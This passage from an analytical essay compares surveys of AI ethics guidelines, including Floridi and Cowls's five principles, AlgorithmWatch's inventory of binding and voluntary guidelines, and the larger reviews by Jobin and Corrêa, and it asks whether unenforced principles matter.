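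None of this refutes the five principles as a summary. Floridi and Cowls compared the subject matter of two fields, and the six documents discuss benefit, harm and fairness whether or not AI developers form a profession. Mittelstadt's argument does give reason to doubt that the headings will guide conduct as they do in hospitals. Floridi and colleagues had seen part of this problem and recommended codes of conduct for AI professions like those for doctors and lawyers, a European oversight agency, and possibly an ombudsperson for complaints. If Mittelstadt is right, most of the practical effect would have to come from institutions like these. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, so the difference in legal accountability between medicine and AI is smaller there than it was in 2019.

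### How much five words can hold

Mittelstadt also thinks that the apparent consensus on principles hides deep disagreement. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, because people with different political and philosophical beliefs can reasonably disagree about what they mean, and the different meanings lead to different demands in practice. Floridi and Cowls call the overlap between the documents "impressive and reassuring", though they accept that the meaning of each principle is contested and that the documents often use similar terms for different things.

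All 47 principles fit under the five, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the five are so broad. It is hard to think of a moral demand on AI that doesn't come under doing good, avoiding harm, respecting choice, being fair, or being open and answerable. Japan's principle of fair competition, which fits awkwardly into the Berkman Klein themes, would go easily under justice. Forty-seven statements by people who disagreed sharply would probably have fitted too.

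The documents' versions of beneficence differ. The Montreal Declaration promotes the well-being of "all sentient creatures", while the IEEE gives priority to human well-being. A system that made intensive pig farming cheaper might count as beneficial by the IEEE's standard and harmful by Montreal's, yet Floridi and Cowls mark both documents as including beneficence.

The number of principles is flexible for the same reason. Critics who derive explicability from the other four could sort the statements under four headings. Adams mentions a rival proposal by Loi and colleagues to add control, transparency and accountability to the four bioethical principles, which makes seven. Any of these lists could probably cover all 47 statements. The table's empty cells are more informative than the full ones because they show which subjects Floridi and Cowls couldn't find in a document even under such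 broad headings.

Floridi and Cowls admit that their six documents all come from Western liberal democracies or from initiatives with global scope, and say the framework would benefit from other perspectives, particularly China's. Adding Chinese documents might well have left the five headings intact. Any differences would more likely be in how the documents define harm or whose choices they protect, which a table of marks can't record.

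### Influence on the European guidelines and the OECD

According to Floridi and Cowls, the HLEG guidelines "largely adopted" the framework and then influenced the OECD's principles. Their table also includes three later documents, *AI4People*, the HLEG guidelines and the OECD's recommendation, and marks all five principles as present in each. This is expected for *AI4People*, because the five principles appeared there in 2018.

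The final HLEG guidelines name four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They leave out beneficence, and the table doesn't show this omission. The table's mark for beneficence is defensible, because the guidelines include societal and environmental well-being among seven more specific requirements, and Floridi and Cowls also cite the group's draft of December 2018. "Largely adopted" is still a fair description, since the guidelines include four of the five principles and "explicability" is an unusual enough word to suggest direct borrowing.

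The guidelines influenced European law mainly through their seven requirements. Stix (2021) reports in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the European Commission used these requirements as the basis for the obligations on high-risk systems in its initial legislative proposal.

The link to the OECD is harder to establish. The OECD's experts held their last meeting in February 2019, two months before the final HLEG guidelines appeared, so any influence on those meetings must have come from the earlier draft or from personal contacts. The governments that adopted the OECD's text in May need not have had any view on Floridi and Cowls's framework.

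Floridi and Cowls disclose that Floridi chaired AI4People, that Cowls was its rapporteur, and that Floridi was also a member of the expert group that wrote the HLEG guidelines. The guidelines are therefore evidence that the framework had influence, but not that an independent group arrived at the same principles. Floridi also acknowledges funding from Google, Facebook and a British research council. Both companies had a stake in how governments would regulate AI, though the funding doesn't show that either shaped the framework. Stix notes that critics separately accused industry of having too much influence over the HLEG guidelines.

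## Listing guidelines and asking who enforces them: AlgorithmWatch and the larger reviews

The Berkman Klein team, like Floridi and Cowls, compared what principles documents contain, while AlgorithmWatch asked what happens to an organisation that breaks its own rules. The wording of a principle usually doesn't show this, so AlgorithmWatch needed a long list of guidelines and some knowledge of the organisations behind them.

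### A list without a budget

AlgorithmWatch launched the inventory in April 2019, and it had grown to 83 entries by the organization's interim review later that year. *Viel Lärm um Wenig*, by AlgorithmWatch researcher Veronika Thiel, reports 109 entries from 95 issuers by October. The revised inventory of April 2020 had more than 160. AlgorithmWatch funded the work from its own resources. It tried to crowdsource the upkeep, but this failed, and in April 2024 it stopped taking submissions and left the list online as an archive.

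The size of the inventory is uncertain. AlgorithmWatch gives the total as 167 on the home page and 173 on the page that explains the project, while the archived list had 157 rows in August 2026. Three documents appear twice: the Villani report on French AI strategy, a policy paper by the Internet Society, and a paper on gender inclusion. UNESCO has three entries, each listed under a different type of issuer. Some entries are hardly guidelines, such as a research agenda on AI governance from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which nobody could comply with.

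These slips barely affect AlgorithmWatch's main finding, since ten enforceable guidelines would be a small share of any of these totals. But they make percentages calculated from the list less exact than they look.

### Three labels

Haas and Gießler sorted the guidelines by whether the issuer has the means to ensure compliance:

- A **binding agreement** comes from an organisation that can sanction non-compliance. Examples include a professional association's rules and a certificate that the issuer can revoke. A company also qualifies if it has an ethics board or ombudsperson whom people can contact about a violation and who can at least question the company's decision.
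- A **voluntary commitment** is a clear set of rules that an organisation or person agrees to follow, without specifying what happens if they don't. Oaths and many codes of conduct are of this kind.
- A **recommendation** is addressed to others, or calls for measures that the issuer can't carry out itself.

The threshold for a company's rules to count as binding is low, because an ombudsperson who can question decisions is enough to meet it, even if that person can't correct them.

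Most entries in AlgorithmWatch's inventory are recommendations. A tally by netidee, an Austrian funding programme for internet projects, gives 115 recommendations, 44 voluntary commitments and 8 binding agreements. Since a recommendation is a request to someone else, its issuer can't normally enforce it. Without the recommendations, 8 of 52 guidelines (15%) are binding, compared with 8 of 167 (5%) overall. The 15% figure is the fairer measure of how often organisations make rules binding when they could enforce them.

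Thiel had made a similar adjustment in October 2019. She picked out 32 of the 109 entries, such as pledges by companies, that she thought should have had some means of implementation. Only three clearly had one. In four more, the issuer mentioned oversight but left the overseers' authority unclear, and she found nothing in the other 25.

### Ten enforceable guidelines, or eight

In April 2020, Haas and Gießler considered ten of the documents enforceable. In the rest, companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while governments mainly made recommendations. Many issuers played down their guidelines as an orientation aid or a proposal. Most of the documents came from Europe and the United States. The archived list has one entry from Africa, by a South African group, and none from Latin America.

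Haas and Gießler also judged that the IEEE's guidelines had largely failed, because Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement them despite employing many IEEE members. They cited no evidence about what the companies did. Still, the example shows a limit of professional codes, since an engineers' association can discipline engineers but has no authority over their employers.

Only eight entries in the archive are labelled "Binding agreement". The list has ten fewer rows than its stated total of 167, but the missing rows probably don't explain the difference from Haas and Gießler's count, because netidee's tally adds up to 167 and also includes eight binding agreements. Haas and Gießler may have relabelled two documents or judged enforcement mechanisms by a different standard.

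Two of the eight come from Canadian public bodies and two from little-known private initiatives, ADEL and reputable AI. The other four are Telefónica's principles, an ACM statement on algorithms, a White House document and a Google advisory council.

The ACM's statement shows how uncertain the "binding" label can be. Thiel looked for a public sign that the ACM enforced the statement and found none, but AlgorithmWatch later labelled it binding, possibly because the ACM can expel members. However, the IEEE and the German Society of Informatics are also professional associations, and none of their entries has that label.

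The White House document is guidance for federal agencies on regulating AI, and it was still a draft when AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory. It would mostly bind those agencies to restraint, asking them to avoid measures that would needlessly hamper innovation.

Google's entry is its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a panel of outside experts that could only give advice. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April after employees and others objected to some of its members. The council had been gone for a year when Haas and Gießler published their revised categories.

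### The same documents in three projects

Some documents appear in more than one of the three projects, and the researchers treated them quite differently.

| Document | Berkman Klein report | Floridi and Cowls | Label in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica's principles | Included, with no accountability code | Not included | Binding agreement |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Excluded as regulation | Not included | Binding agreement |
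| OECD principles | Included, in one entry with the G20's | Compared afterwards; all five principles present | Recommendation |
| G20 principles | Included, in one entry with the OECD's | Not included | Voluntary commitment |
| Asilomar principles | Included | One of the six; all five principles present | Voluntary commitment |

The most striking case is Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications company. Its principles were the only document in which Fjeld and colleagues found nothing to code under accountability, yet AlgorithmWatch labels them binding. Both results can be right, because a company can have a complaints procedure that its principles don't mention. A company can also promise accountability without setting up any procedure. AlgorithmWatch's entry for Telefónica includes an additional link, and its list of contributors includes Richard Benjamins, who worked on AI at the company,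 so the label may rest on information that is not in the principles.

Canada's directive sets rules that federal departments must follow when they automate decisions about people. The Berkman Klein team excluded it as regulation. AlgorithmWatch also leaves out legislation but includes the directive, presumably because it is an internal government policy rather than an act of parliament. Both surveys omit principles that a government has turned into law, so neither can show how often this happens.

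The G20 took the wording of its principles from the OECD, but AlgorithmWatch gave the two texts different labels. This is defensible because the OECD's council makes recommendations to governments while the G20's leaders were speaking for themselves, but the governments that adopted the OECD's text were committing themselves too. The G20 version did bring in another major government, China, which signed it along with the United States, according to the Berlin Policy Journal.

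AlgorithmWatch lists all six of Floridi and Cowls's sources in its inventory and labels none of them binding. The Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and the Partnership on AI's tenets are labeled voluntary commitments. The documents from the IEEE, the European Group on Ethics and the House of Lords committee are labeled recommendations. The five principles therefore summarize what six groups promised or asked for, and going by those labels, none of the groups had a way to make anyone comply.

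AlgorithmWatch's approach also has a weakness, because its researchers looked for public signs of enforcement and did not audit the organisations. They would miss an effective review process that a company kept private, and they could give a company credit for announcing a council that did nothing.

### Larger samples

Two academic reviews read more documents than the Berkman Klein team did, and they searched more systematically than AlgorithmWatch.

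Jobin and colleagues adapted PRISMA, a standard procedure for documenting how a review found its sources. They first found 27 documents through four web pages that collected links to guidelines, then 28 through Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles", and 17 through references in the documents they already had. They added another 12 while monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019, for a total of 84.

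One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
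| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

The figure for privacy is far below the Berkman Klein report's 97%. Part of the gap probably comes from that report's choice of prominent documents, which tend to be more thorough. The two studies also define privacy differently. Fjeld and colleagues include consent among their eight privacy codes, while Jobin and colleagues place it under freedom and autonomy, and count only mentions of privacy and of personal or private information as privacy. A document that required consent but never used those terms could therefore count towards privacy in the Berkman Klein report but not in Jobin and colleagues' study.

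Jobin and colleagues also found conflicting recommendations. Some documents call for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while others recommend giving people more control over their data, which could make such datasets harder to assemble. The documents also differ on who can be responsible for an AI system's decisions. Most assume it must be a person or an organisation, but the software company Sage wanted to hold AI itself accountable.

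The United States (20 documents) and the United Kingdom (14) accounted for two-fifths of the set. None of the documents came from an African or South American country. The researchers could read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they would have missed any guidelines that existed only in Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a review led from Brazil, covered 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers divided the documents among themselves and recorded the principles in each, then one person reviewed all 200 to keep the classification consistent. The team identified 17 principles. The five most common were similar to those of Jobin and colleagues, but included reliability and safety, at 78%. The team recorded 137 descriptions of privacy, which would be 69% of the documents, between the figures in the other two studies.

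Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents as soft law and found legally binding rules in only 4.5%. The figures overlap because a document could contain both. Only 18.7% of documents from government institutions proposed binding rules. The 4.5% is close to the 5% of AlgorithmWatch's entries that are binding, but Corrêa and colleagues asked whether a document proposed legal obligations, whereas AlgorithmWatch asked whether the issuer could punish a breach.

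The geography changed little with the larger sample. The United States issued 29% of the documents, the United Kingdom 12% and Germany 10%, compared with 5.5% for China and 3.5% for all of Latin America. But Corrêa and colleagues built their collection partly from AlgorithmWatch's inventory and inherited some of its gaps, so the similar result is not independent confirmation. They warn against concluding that the missing countries have no debate about AI ethics, and point to African research and data protection laws that a search for guidelines misses.

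### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews mostly support the finding that documents use the same broad headings. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) compares 45 national declarations and nine from international actors such as the OECD and the EU, published between 2017 and 2025. It reports "universal adoption" of societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy, and 75% adoption of transparency and security.

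These percentages seem to count regions, not declarations. The study covers four regions and treats a principle as dominant in a region if more than half of that region's declarations include it, so 75% would mean three regions out of four. A principle could then score 100% even if nearly half the declarations in every region left it out, so the result is consistent with Jobin and colleagues' finding that no principle was common to all documents. Its countries were also chosen for their prominence in earlier comparisons, which makes the study likely to reproduce the results of those comparisons.

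*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several earlier reviews. The number of shared principles they list ranges from three in a review of 22 guidelines to ten in a review of 27. Fairness or justice is on every list, but privacy isn't one of Floridi and Cowls's five headings.

Agreement may be spreading from principles to practices. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), which draws on nine earlier reviews, found growing support for ethics review boards, algorithm audits and better documentation. It also concluded that researchers still need to test whether these practices work.

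The geographical finding has held up less well, at least for governments. Faveri and Bhasin avoided the bias of a web search by checking each country on a list of 205 for a national AI strategy. They found 95 strategies by the end of 2025, up from 49 five years earlier, and another 30 in preparation. National strategies in the African Union follow the Union's own strategy more closely than those in the EU or the Nordic-Baltic region follow their regional strategies. Governments still differ on public participation and on principles such as diversity and inclusion.

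Strategies are broader than principles documents, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but they do show that far more governments now publish their views on AI than the reviews of 2019 and 2020 would suggest. Endorsement has also spread. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) names Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among the non-member countries that adhere to the OECD's principles. Adhering to the principles doesn't mean a country helped write them, and we can't tell from this evidence whether companies and campaign groups outside the rich countries have gained more influence.

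### Can a guideline be worse than nothing?

Haas and Gießler asked in 2020 whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might be more harmful than none. They would be more harmful only if they displaced something better, such as a law or closer public scrutiny. Haas and Gießler name no case of this. The European Union passed its AI Act despite years of voluntary principles, though we can't know whether it would have acted sooner or more strictly without them.

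In 2019 AlgorithmWatch had taken a milder view. It called public commitments "not meaningless", because employees, advocacy groups and academics could try to hold the issuer to them. It still thought people were justified in assuming that a commitment without any governance mechanism was window-dressing unless the issuer proved otherwise.

Apple's conduct partly supports both views. The company belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose tenets include working to protect people's privacy. According to Thiel, Apple nevertheless had staff listen to recordings of people using its Siri assistant, and stopped only after a public outcry and the threat of a class action. The tenets didn't prevent the practice. At most, critics could quote them as a promise, and the outcry might well have happened without them.

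Google's 2018 principles, a voluntary commitment in the inventory, probably had more effect. In October 2018 the company cited them as one reason for not bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, though it also said it lacked some of the required certifications. Because its pledges on weapons and surveillance were specific, outsiders could see what Google had withdrawn when it dropped them in February 2025. Not every revision withdraws commitments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that the OECD's May 2024 revision names fairness and privacy in the heading of its principle on human rights.

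*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that such documents have changed how people design AI systems, but it relies on Mittelstadt's 2019 article for this and adds no newer test. On the available evidence, the milder view seems closer to the truth for specific commitments, and the harsher view for vague ones. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can treat a company's broken promise as a deceptive practice, and has done so with privacy policies. It could enforce a promise not to build surveillance tools much more easily than a promise to be socially beneficial.
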